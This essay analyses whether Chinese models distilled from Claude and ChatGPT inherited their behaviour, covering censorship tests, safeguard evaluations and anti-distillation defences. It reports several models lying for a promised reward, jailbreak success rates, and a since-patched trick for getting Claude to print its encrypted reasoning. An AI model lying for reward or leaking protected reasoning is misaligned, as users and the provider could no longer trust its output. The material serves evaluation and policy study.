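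For the censorship test, the researchers asked factual questions on six topics that China restricts, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and made 48 requests to each model under each identity. GPT-4.1 classified each answer as uncensored, evasive or a refusal. The Western models gave uncensored answers more than 95% of the time, even when the prompt identified them as GLM or DeepSeek.

GLM-5.2 gave uncensored answers 17% of the time by default and 85% of the time when told it was Claude. But prompts that named other Western developers had a similar effect, with rates of 62% to 81%, while one that named a Beijing developer produced 27%. With 48 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the Claude figure is about 73% to 93%, so the difference between 85% and 81% could easily be chance. GLM seems to have learned to censor when the context suggests a Chinese developer. Its ability to answer frankly could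 have come from ordinary web text as well as from Claude.

Qwen3-235B recited the official position under every identity the prompt assigned. Moonshot's service rejected 40 of the 48 requests to Kimi K3 before they reached the model, regardless of the assigned identity. K3 answered the other eight, which were about Xinjiang, with the official position. Most of the censorship in Kimi's results therefore came from a filter, and the test provides little evidence of what K3 itself had learned about the five blocked topics.

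The researchers also used five scenarios that promised the model a reward for lying. In one, a hiring manager claims to have asked for a summary of a 50-page document half an hour earlier, and says only candidates who have finished the summary will get the job. With no system prompt, GLM made up a summary of the nonexistent document.

| Model | Lied with no assigned identity | Lied as Claude |
|---|---|---|
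| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63–69% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87% | 97% |

GLM's rate fell to between 20% and 40% when the prompt called it ChatGPT, GLM or simply a helpful assistant, and to 43% when the prompt contained only the date. The improvement therefore had little to do with Claude. Most of it apparently came from signs that the model was in use as an assistant, which any assistant's name would provide.

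Kimi's honesty matched Claude's without any prompting. The MATS researchers nevertheless concluded that Kimi had learned to act like a generic well-behaved assistant and was not a copy of Claude. Its results were as close to GPT-5.2's as to Claude's, and it rarely used Claude's "direct with you" opening. The evidence from the word "genuinely" is less clear-cut, since it appeared in 92% of Claude's answers, 56% of Kimi's and 37% of GPT-5.2's.

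Their conclusion is reasonable, but the deception scores are weak evidence for it. Three models that almost never lie will score nearly the same wherever they learned not to. Kimi could have learned honesty from Claude's answers, from OpenAI's or from Moonshot's own training. Calling this behaviour Western is also misleading, since Llama and Gemma lied more often than GLM did.

### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

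Anthropic warned that distillation could spread dangerous capabilities "with many protections stripped out entirely". The White House memo of April 2026 went further, saying that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" (quoted by ASIS International). Kimi's honesty, such as not lying to a hiring manager, doesn't refute either claim, because an honest model may still help someone write malware.

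DeepSeek's models have done very badly on tests of resistance to misuse. In February 2025, Fortune reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 jailbreak prompts on R1, which blocked none of them. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them, an updated R1, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

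CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its tests therefore excluded any filters in DeepSeek's service, which had made a large difference when the company tested R1. But filters did not stop attacks on a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organization FAR.AI, describes attacks through the official API that succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding.

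Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), refusing most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It still refused most of them under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. But it refused none of ten tasks that had it work as an agent to develop an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

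These comparisons also depend on what each company supplies along with its model. CAISI tested the American models with their external filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none because CAISI ran it from downloaded weights. The comparison is fair for judging how easily someone could misuse each product, but poor for judging what GLM might have learned from Claude, since distillation wouldn't transfer the filters.

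Kimi K3 had weak safeguards against hacking despite its honesty. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, asked K3 to develop exploits and attack a simulated company network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either. In one of ten attempts on the network, it completed all 32 steps of the attack. The closed American models were tested with their filters switched off, so the evaluation can't show whether K3 refuses less than they do in normal use.

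This was the UK institute's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model, according to an article in Just Security. Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release but the government did not publish the results. Public evidence on Chinese models' safeguards is therefore patchy, especially for the first months after each release.

The evaluations so far support the claim that several Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, but they don't show that distillation is the reason. A developer can produce a model with weak safeguards by doing too little safety training, whatever text it used to teach the model to code.

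Weak protection isn't peculiar to companies accused of distillation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on current harms using nine indicators. Anthropic got a B−, Z.ai and Alibaba a C−, DeepSeek and Meta a D−, and xAI and Mistral an F. Anthropic has accused both Z.ai and Alibaba of distilling Claude, yet they scored higher than three Western developers. This evidence is indirect because the index doesn't assess only models' refusals.

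GLM-5.2's results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that protections are "stripped out entirely", although most of the Zhipu activity that Anthropic counted may have happened too late to affect the model, which was released on June 16.

Anthropic's warning is more convincing as a claim that a company can acquire a capability without the protections that went with it. GLM's refusals of openly malicious requests didn't extend to agent tasks, where the same skills could do more damage. This could happen if Z.ai trained on a teacher model's hacking work without its refusals, as Anthropic alleges it tried to do, or equally if Z.ai learned those skills independently and wrote its safety examples mostly as chat questions.

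### Political censorship

Censorship of Chinese politics is the clearest example of a behaviour that Chinese models did not learn from Western teacher models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five non-Chinese models 145 political questions, repeating each question 100 times. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that had been censored on social media.

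BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No non-Chinese model refused more than 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain it. Some of the models' answers were false; one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

One of ChatGLM's refusals read, in translation, "I'm very sorry, as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". ChatGPT could have written much the same sentence in 2023, and ChatGLM may have learned this wording from ChatGPT's output. But GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, so a Chinese model must have learned elsewhere which political topics to refuse.

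Chinese regulation is the obvious source of these refusals. Rules that took effect on August 15, 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. The version of ChatGLM in the study was released before the rules took effect, and it refused least often of the four Chinese models. Pan and Xu found this suggestive of regulatory influence but noted that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

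Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a tighter test. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government between versions. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Models | Activity in China | Activity in a foreign democracy | Activity in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
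| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, explained how to organize a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The American models also refused more often when the activity was in China, so a Chinese model could have learned a little of this reluctance from them. But the difference in refusal rates between China and a foreign country was 62 percentage points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones.

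The Chinese models also refused requests for help organizing people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54% of requests about organizing and 24% of those about opinion. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors focus on posts that could bring people together and tolerate a good deal of criticism. The models' refusals seem to follow a similar pattern, which they are unlikely to have learned from Claude. However, they refused to help with criticism more often than that research would predict, rejecting 42% of requests that opposed the government but didn't involve organizing anyone.

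The form of this censorship varies by language. In English, the models usually refused outright. Deflections, such as directing the user to official channels, made up 2% of their answers in English and 23% in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues counted only explicit refusals, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. This difference narrowed when they also counted deflections.

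Overall refusal rates can hide the difference between Chinese and Western models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) gives rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5, and 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rates fall between those of the two OpenAI models, but its refusals were concentrated on subjects such as the political persecution of intellectuals in China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) similarly reports that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions.

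Chinese models also differ from Western ones in the political claims they make. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Moonshot may have concentrated its political training on Chinese, or the model may have absorbed more official material from Chinese text.

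In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) looked for political leanings indirectly, by having 19 models describe 3,991 public figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. Chinese models working in Chinese described Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders more favourably than American models working in English did, and Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less favourably.

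The Chinese models also differed from one another. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than the others to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba wanted Qwen to compete internationally and Baidu was aiming at the Chinese market. A company's choice of market could therefore make its model look more Western, whether or not the model was trained on Western model outputs.

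### Moral and cultural values

Chinese models look much more American on questions of private morality. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models in Chinese and English. One had 36 statements about moral values, which 517 Chinese and 515 American people had also rated. The other had 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people.

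Haslett and colleagues measured how closely each model agreed with each person using cosine similarity,

s = (h · m) / (‖h‖ ‖m‖)

where h is the list of one person's ratings and m is the model's. They first rescaled each list to have an average of zero, which makes s the same as an ordinary correlation. A score of 1 means that the person and the model ranked the items in the same way with the same relative gaps, even if one of them gave higher ratings throughout.

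All 20 models answered the World Values Survey questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. Their similarity to Americans was on average about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was from China, reduced the gap only slightly. Both groups of models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment, than the Chinese respondents.

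Distillation is one possible reason, and Haslett and colleagues mention OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek. They also cite the amount of English on the web and the common practice of training assistants to be harmless. The largest difference on the moral questionnaire was in statements about care for others, which Americans and the models rated much higher than Chinese respondents did. Training a model to avoid harm would probably raise those ratings without using any text from Claude or ChatGPT.

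Another comparison gives some reason to doubt that copying explains the American answers. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 gave answers close to those of Americans on a survey of cultural values, even when prompted in Chinese. GPT-4 was closer to China when prompted in English, and GPT-4o could be steered towards either country. V3 came out about eight months before GPT-5, so it can't have learned its answers from GPT-5. It could have learned them from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but it resembled those models less.

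Not every study finds that Chinese models have American values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared models in their home languages and found that Qwen's answers were close to Chinese values on every dimension, while DeepSeek's diverged from Chinese values. In a small set of examples in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 described the customs of several cultures when asked in English how to receive blessings from elders, but only Chinese customs when asked in Chinese.

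The method probably explains some of this disagreement. Haslett and colleagues required a single number for each statement, so a model could not describe how customs differ. The subject also matters, since a model can give an American-looking answer about divorce and the official Chinese answer about Taiwan. Similarly, the Claude-tuned Qwen kept Beijing's position on Taiwan while often calling itself Claude. Chinese regulators have strong reasons to check answers about Taiwan and much less reason to check answers about divorce.

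### Inheritance or similar training

Of the traits discussed here, Kimi's honesty and Chinese models' liberal answers about private morality best fit inheritance from Western models, but they are weak evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude, however closely the two models match. Kimi would probably still have scored near zero on the deception test and given fairly liberal answers about divorce if Moonshot had never used Claude's answers, and had instead trained Kimi on English web text and had its own staff reward honest, harmless replies.

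Censorship is easier to attribute because the proposed teacher models hardly show it. If GPT-4o answers a question about a dissident and DeepSeek refuses, DeepSeek didn't learn that refusal by copying GPT-4o. The refusal must come from DeepSeek's own training, Chinese source text or a filter. Liu and colleagues point out that here, too, behaviour alone can't show which source is responsible. A filter is the easiest to identify, as when Moonshot's service returned an error before Kimi could answer.

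Weak safeguards are hard to interpret because different training histories would lead to the same behaviour. A model that helps with an exploit may have learned from a teacher that also helped, or may have learned the skill from public code. It may also have learned to refuse, then stopped refusing after later training.

The best way to separate these explanations would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with the Western model's answers and one without, and keep the rest of the training identical. Moonshot or DeepSeek could do this with its own data. An outsider who downloads Kimi can train it on more of Claude's text, but can't remove the effect of any Claude text already used in its training.

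## Whether withholding research would close this channel

Ball and Hackemann argue that published alignment methods also help censors. One reply is that Chinese developers never needed the papers:

1. A chatbot's aligned behaviour, such as its manner and its refusals, is visible in its answers.
2. Companies sell those answers, and users post them online.
3. A developer can train a model on the answers without reading any alignment research.
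4. Limits on publishing that research would therefore not have kept the behaviour from reaching Chinese models.

Lambert supports the point about access in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February accusations. Lambert writes that whenever a company sells a model's answers through an API, others will train on them, and that blocking this completely seems almost impossible. But the post is about capability, and Lambert takes no position in it on alignment papers. Anthropic expects distilled models to lose the original's safeguards, so it doubts that training on the answers transfers much alignment.

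Ball and Hackemann oppose a halt to alignment research for different reasons, citing suicides linked to chatbots and the help that unguarded models could give criminals. They also present the opposing view that adults should decide for themselves what to read and that jailbreaks protect this freedom, much as VPNs help people get past internet censorship. They don't discuss distillation, so they neither make nor answer the argument above.

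### Whether developers needed the papers

The argument's first step is true of a model's style of answering. It is only partly true of refusals, since someone has to send prompts that trigger them, and it is false of filters that run outside the model.

The first Chinese projects trained models on ChatGPT's answers, but their developers learned how to collect and use those answers largely from American publications. BELLE followed Alpaca, which had used the published *Self-Instruct* method, and MOSS used Anthropic's published hostile prompts. The claim that developers could do without research is therefore also too strong as an account of these early projects.

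However, most of those publications were about producing training data cheaply. A rule against publishing alignment research might have blocked Anthropic's hostile prompts but not *Self-Instruct*. Chinese engineers would probably also have worked out the basic procedure themselves, since it only requires sending prompts to ChatGPT, saving the replies and running ordinary fine-tuning. ShareGPT's users were posting conversations without any research paper to guide them. Withholding the papers might have delayed the first projects, but it's hard to see how it could have prevented them.

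Withholding research would achieve even less now, because Chinese researchers publish their own distillation methods. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it.

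Research still matters for distilling well. Lambert notes that training on text from a given teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse for no obvious reason, and calls finding out how to use such text "fundamentally a research problem". But Lambert expects Chinese labs to be particularly inventive at distillation, because they are short of chips and buying answers is a way to get more computing power. A policy that assumes they depend on American papers would therefore work poorly against them.

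### What a censor needs

Claude's answers don't show how it was trained. This matters more than it would have in 2023 because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. Lambert explains that in this kind of training, a model has to generate its own answers and learn from their scores, so text collected from another model can't replace that process. A developer needs to know how to run the training, and can learn that from papers or by experiment.

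Some of those papers are now Chinese. DeepSeek's researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization in 2024, and Ball and Hackemann mention it among the methods for training a model on preferences. Chinese developers would still have such methods if American researchers stopped publishing about them.

The behaviour in Western answers is also the wrong behaviour for a censor. GPT-3.5 refused none of Pan and Xu's political questions, so a faithful copy of it would fail the Chinese government's requirements. Ball and Hackemann describe how developers and the state add conformity at several stages:

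- Before training, Chinese companies filter out problematic text and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". The authorities blocked Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, in 2023, and the *People's Daily* built a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models.
- During post-training, developers use the set of prompts that a model must decline. The internet regulator also reportedly requires 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are safe.
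- After the model has written an answer, a filter can remove it. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

Censorship depends little on recent alignment research. Censors used keyword lists and blocked websites long before chatbots existed. Training a model to decline a list of prompts takes only supervised fine-tuning. In Naseh and colleagues' experiment, training a small model on ten censored answers was enough to make it censor its answers to most new questions about Taiwan.

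Publication probably helps a censor more with methods based on written guidelines, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers according to a list of principles. A censor could replace the principles without hiring people to label answers again. Ball and Hackemann report that in May 2024 China's internet regulator revealed plans for a chatbot whose guidelines included Xi's 14-point political philosophy. They don't report how its developers trained it, so the developers may not have drawn on Anthropic's paper.

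The reply to Ball and Hackemann is mostly right about distillation, since secrecy about alignment methods would not have kept ChatGPT's manner out of BELLE or MOSS. But it doesn't answer their worry, which is about methods that can serve any set of values. A developer can't get those methods by copying a chatbot's answers. A better reason to doubt that secrecy would help is that crude methods already censor effectively.

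### Censorship text written by Claude

DeepSeek's use of Claude complicates the claim that a Western teacher model is no help in training a model to censor. In its February disclosure, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as those about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek "likely" wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

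Anthropic did not explain how the training would work, but here is one way it could:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Claude turns a sensitive question into a safe alternative | Reported by Anthropic |
| DeepSeek's own model answers the safe question | Hypothetical |
| DeepSeek pairs this answer with the original, sensitive question and fine-tunes a model on the pair | Hypothetical, though Anthropic infers a purpose of this kind |
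| Claude grades answers against a rubric (a written checklist) | Reported by Anthropic, but without saying that any rubric covered politics |
| DeepSeek uses the grades to train a model towards evasive answers | Hypothetical for politics; Anthropic says only that the grading made Claude function as a reward model |

Suppose the sensitive question is why a certain dissident is in prison, and Claude's alternative question is how Chinese courts handle appeals. DeepSeek's model writes a helpful paragraph about appeals. If DeepSeek then trains a model to give this paragraph in reply to the question about the dissident, the model learns to change the subject to something related and harmless. With enough such pairs, it would probably do the same when asked about dissidents who weren't in the training data.

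Grades could refine the habit. Suppose a rubric rewards answers that avoid the dissident's case but still sound helpful, and the student writes four answers. The paragraph about appeals scores 9 out of 10, a polite change of subject 8, a blunt refusal 3 and a frank account of the case 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each score rᵢ with the group's average r̄ and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

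Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

The average here is 5 and the standard deviation is about 3.67, so the four answers get values of 1.09, 0.82, −0.54 and −1.36. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. The model would learn to avoid both blunt refusals and frank answers, and its censorship would be harder to notice.

Lambert doubts that the grading fed a live reinforcement learning run, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts. But DeepSeek could have saved Claude's grades and trained its own reward model on them later. Lambert also expects the 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That is reasonable for general capability, but it may not hold for censorship, where a few dozen examples can change a model's answers on a whole subject.

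DeepSeek may instead have rewritten the questions to replace risky prompts in a dataset with safe ones, so that the data would pass an inspection. A model trained on the cleaned data would see fewer political questions but wouldn't learn to dodge them. Examples of the rewritten questions, or a count of them, would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic has published neither.

The account shows that a student model doesn't have to inherit its teacher's values. The customer can specify other values in the prompt, as Fudan did when it told text-davinci-003 to play a Chinese assistant. DeepSeek used Claude's ability to follow instructions, and restricting alignment papers would not have affected that. Anthropic could train Claude to decline such requests, but someone studying Chinese censorship might ask for much the same text.

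### Restricting access to answers

American companies and officials have mostly tried to restrict the answers themselves, or the computing power needed to use them. These measures close different routes:

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell in China | Buying access directly | Resellers and disguised accounts |
| Verifying accounts | Posing as a student, researcher or startup | Genuine customers who resell access or conversations |
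| Hiding reasoning traces | Training on the model's full reasoning | Training on its ordinary answers |
| Detecting and banning distillers | Large, repetitive campaigns | Small or well-disguised collections, and answers already saved |
| Restricting chips and data centres | Training large models | Collecting the answers |

Anthropic's regional ban also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but it has not been much of an obstacle. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that replacements for banned accounts appeared within hours. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because people most often exploited these routes to set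 up fraudulent accounts.

Newer defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's software returns this reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with each new message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a customer could edit the conversation before one of these blocks and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The software now returns an error if anything before the block has changed. This check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several other recent models.

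Some models also accept a reasoning block only from the account that created it or from a linked one, so a distiller who loses an account can't easily continue its saved conversations from another account.

Another defence is a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. According to the Chinese journalist 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"), it blocks requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it between certain tags. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

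### Signs that the defences work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more specific claim that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if distillers have become better at hiding, the defences would look more successful than they are.

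The claim about reasoning tokens also has little bearing on alignment. A developer can learn Claude's manner from its ordinary answers, which the encryption doesn't hide. Even if the number of exchanges also fell by 99%, a campaign the size of the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would still collect about 1.5 million. That is 29 times the size of Alpaca's dataset and far more than a student model needs to learn its teacher's style.

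Hiding the reasoning makes the text less useful for teaching skills. 许 reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. The second student still learned to code fairly well, so a distiller who gets only summaries keeps most of the benefit.

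There is some evidence that defences against distillation helped delay a Chinese model. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed that date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One anonymous source said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own count because it concerns a rival's results, but it comes from a single person. The model also had roughly 3 trillion parameters, and large models often run late for other reasons.

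Delays to Chinese models will be harder to interpret after November 19, because they could reflect a shortage of Claude's answers, a shortage of chips, or both. A Commerce Department rule that took effect that day requires licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' sources expect the rule to delay GLM-5.5 further, and Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure from both the US government and American AI companies.

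### Official action since April

Besides sharing intelligence, the White House promised in its April 2026 memo to help companies coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments and sent Beijing a formal complaint. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) argues that these steps were reasonable but would not stop Chinese labs, and that the memo left out the government's most effective tool, export controls on chips.

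Diplomacy has produced little so far. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended distillation and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Just Security proposes much stronger action in stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The government would then sanction executives and resellers, and later the companies themselves. The proposal exempts talks on AI safety so that a dispute over distillation doesn't end cooperation on safety. It also acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

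As of October, the US government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The November rule on computing power went further than the April memo, but its effect on alignment is indirect. A developer with fewer chips can still fine-tune a model on a few thousand of Claude's answers, because this takes very little computing.

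### Conversations bought from other people

Purchased conversations are probably the hardest route to close. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls buying them "an elusive vector". ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists purchases of user transcripts from resellers among the methods in Anthropic's September report. The prompts may have come from ordinary users, so they would not look like distillation when Claude answered them.

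Developers can also keep using answers they have already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can save the useful answers from an expensive query and reuse them to train local models. Anthropic can't retrieve those answers by banning the account that collected them. A student model trained on old conversations would learn the manner and refusals of an older Claude, but the age of the data matters less for alignment than for coding, where teacher models go out of date quickly.

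Bought conversations, like the customer conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved, may contain more of Claude's manner and refusals than answers to a developer's own prompts do. The defences that work best against organized campaigns could therefore push developers from narrow coding tasks towards text that contains more of Claude's general behaviour. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened.

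### Costs to users and researchers

Legitimate developers have to adapt to the new checks. Many programs shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through, and each of these edits can now cause an error. A developer can drop the affected reasoning blocks instead, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude produces and customers pay for.

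According to 许, the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A company that sends a million requests could still have several hundred blocked by mistake. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so the company would pay for those too.

Anthropic also says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. As the company acknowledges, illicit distillers are paying customers, and a provider that does nothing keeps their money. Distillers can also switch to a model with weaker protection, as Zhipu did when Claude Fable's safeguards hindered it. One provider's restrictions will have a limited effect unless most of its competitors adopt similar ones.

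Researchers also lose access. Google used to show Gemini's full reasoning, and some prominent early research on reasoning models built on it. The company soon hid the traces, and Lambert thinks it probably did so for fear of distillation. Academics outside the big companies now have less to work with when checking whether a model's reasoning matches its answers. In 2022 and 2023, American academics and open-model builders also worried that training on commercial models' outputs would breach the providers' terms. That worry faded later in 2024, and Lambert knows of no action against smaller builders, but tougher enforcement against Chinese firms could revive it.

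Withholding alignment research would deprive outside researchers of the methods they need to find flaws in alignment training, while Claude's answers would still be for sale. If the aim is to stop distillation, restricting access to Claude at least targets the outputs that developers copy.

### American products built on Chinese models

Borrowing also goes in the other direction. Hsiao (July 2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. These developers don't need fake accounts, because the Chinese companies publish the weights for others to use.

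Building on a model's weights transfers much more than training on its answers does. An American product built this way starts with all of the Chinese model's behaviors, including its refusals, its political positions and any gaps in its safety training. The developer acquires these without having to prompt for them, and may not know they are there. Ball and Hackemann note that further training can remove what post-training added, but that changes to the pretraining data are harder to undo. An American company could probably train a Chinese model to discuss Tiananmen, but would find it harder to supply facts filtered out of the pretraining text.

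Some of the censorship might disappear without any retraining, since an American product would normally give the model a new name. In the MATS tests, a Western identity made GLM-5.2 much more open about Chinese politics, but not Qwen3-235B.
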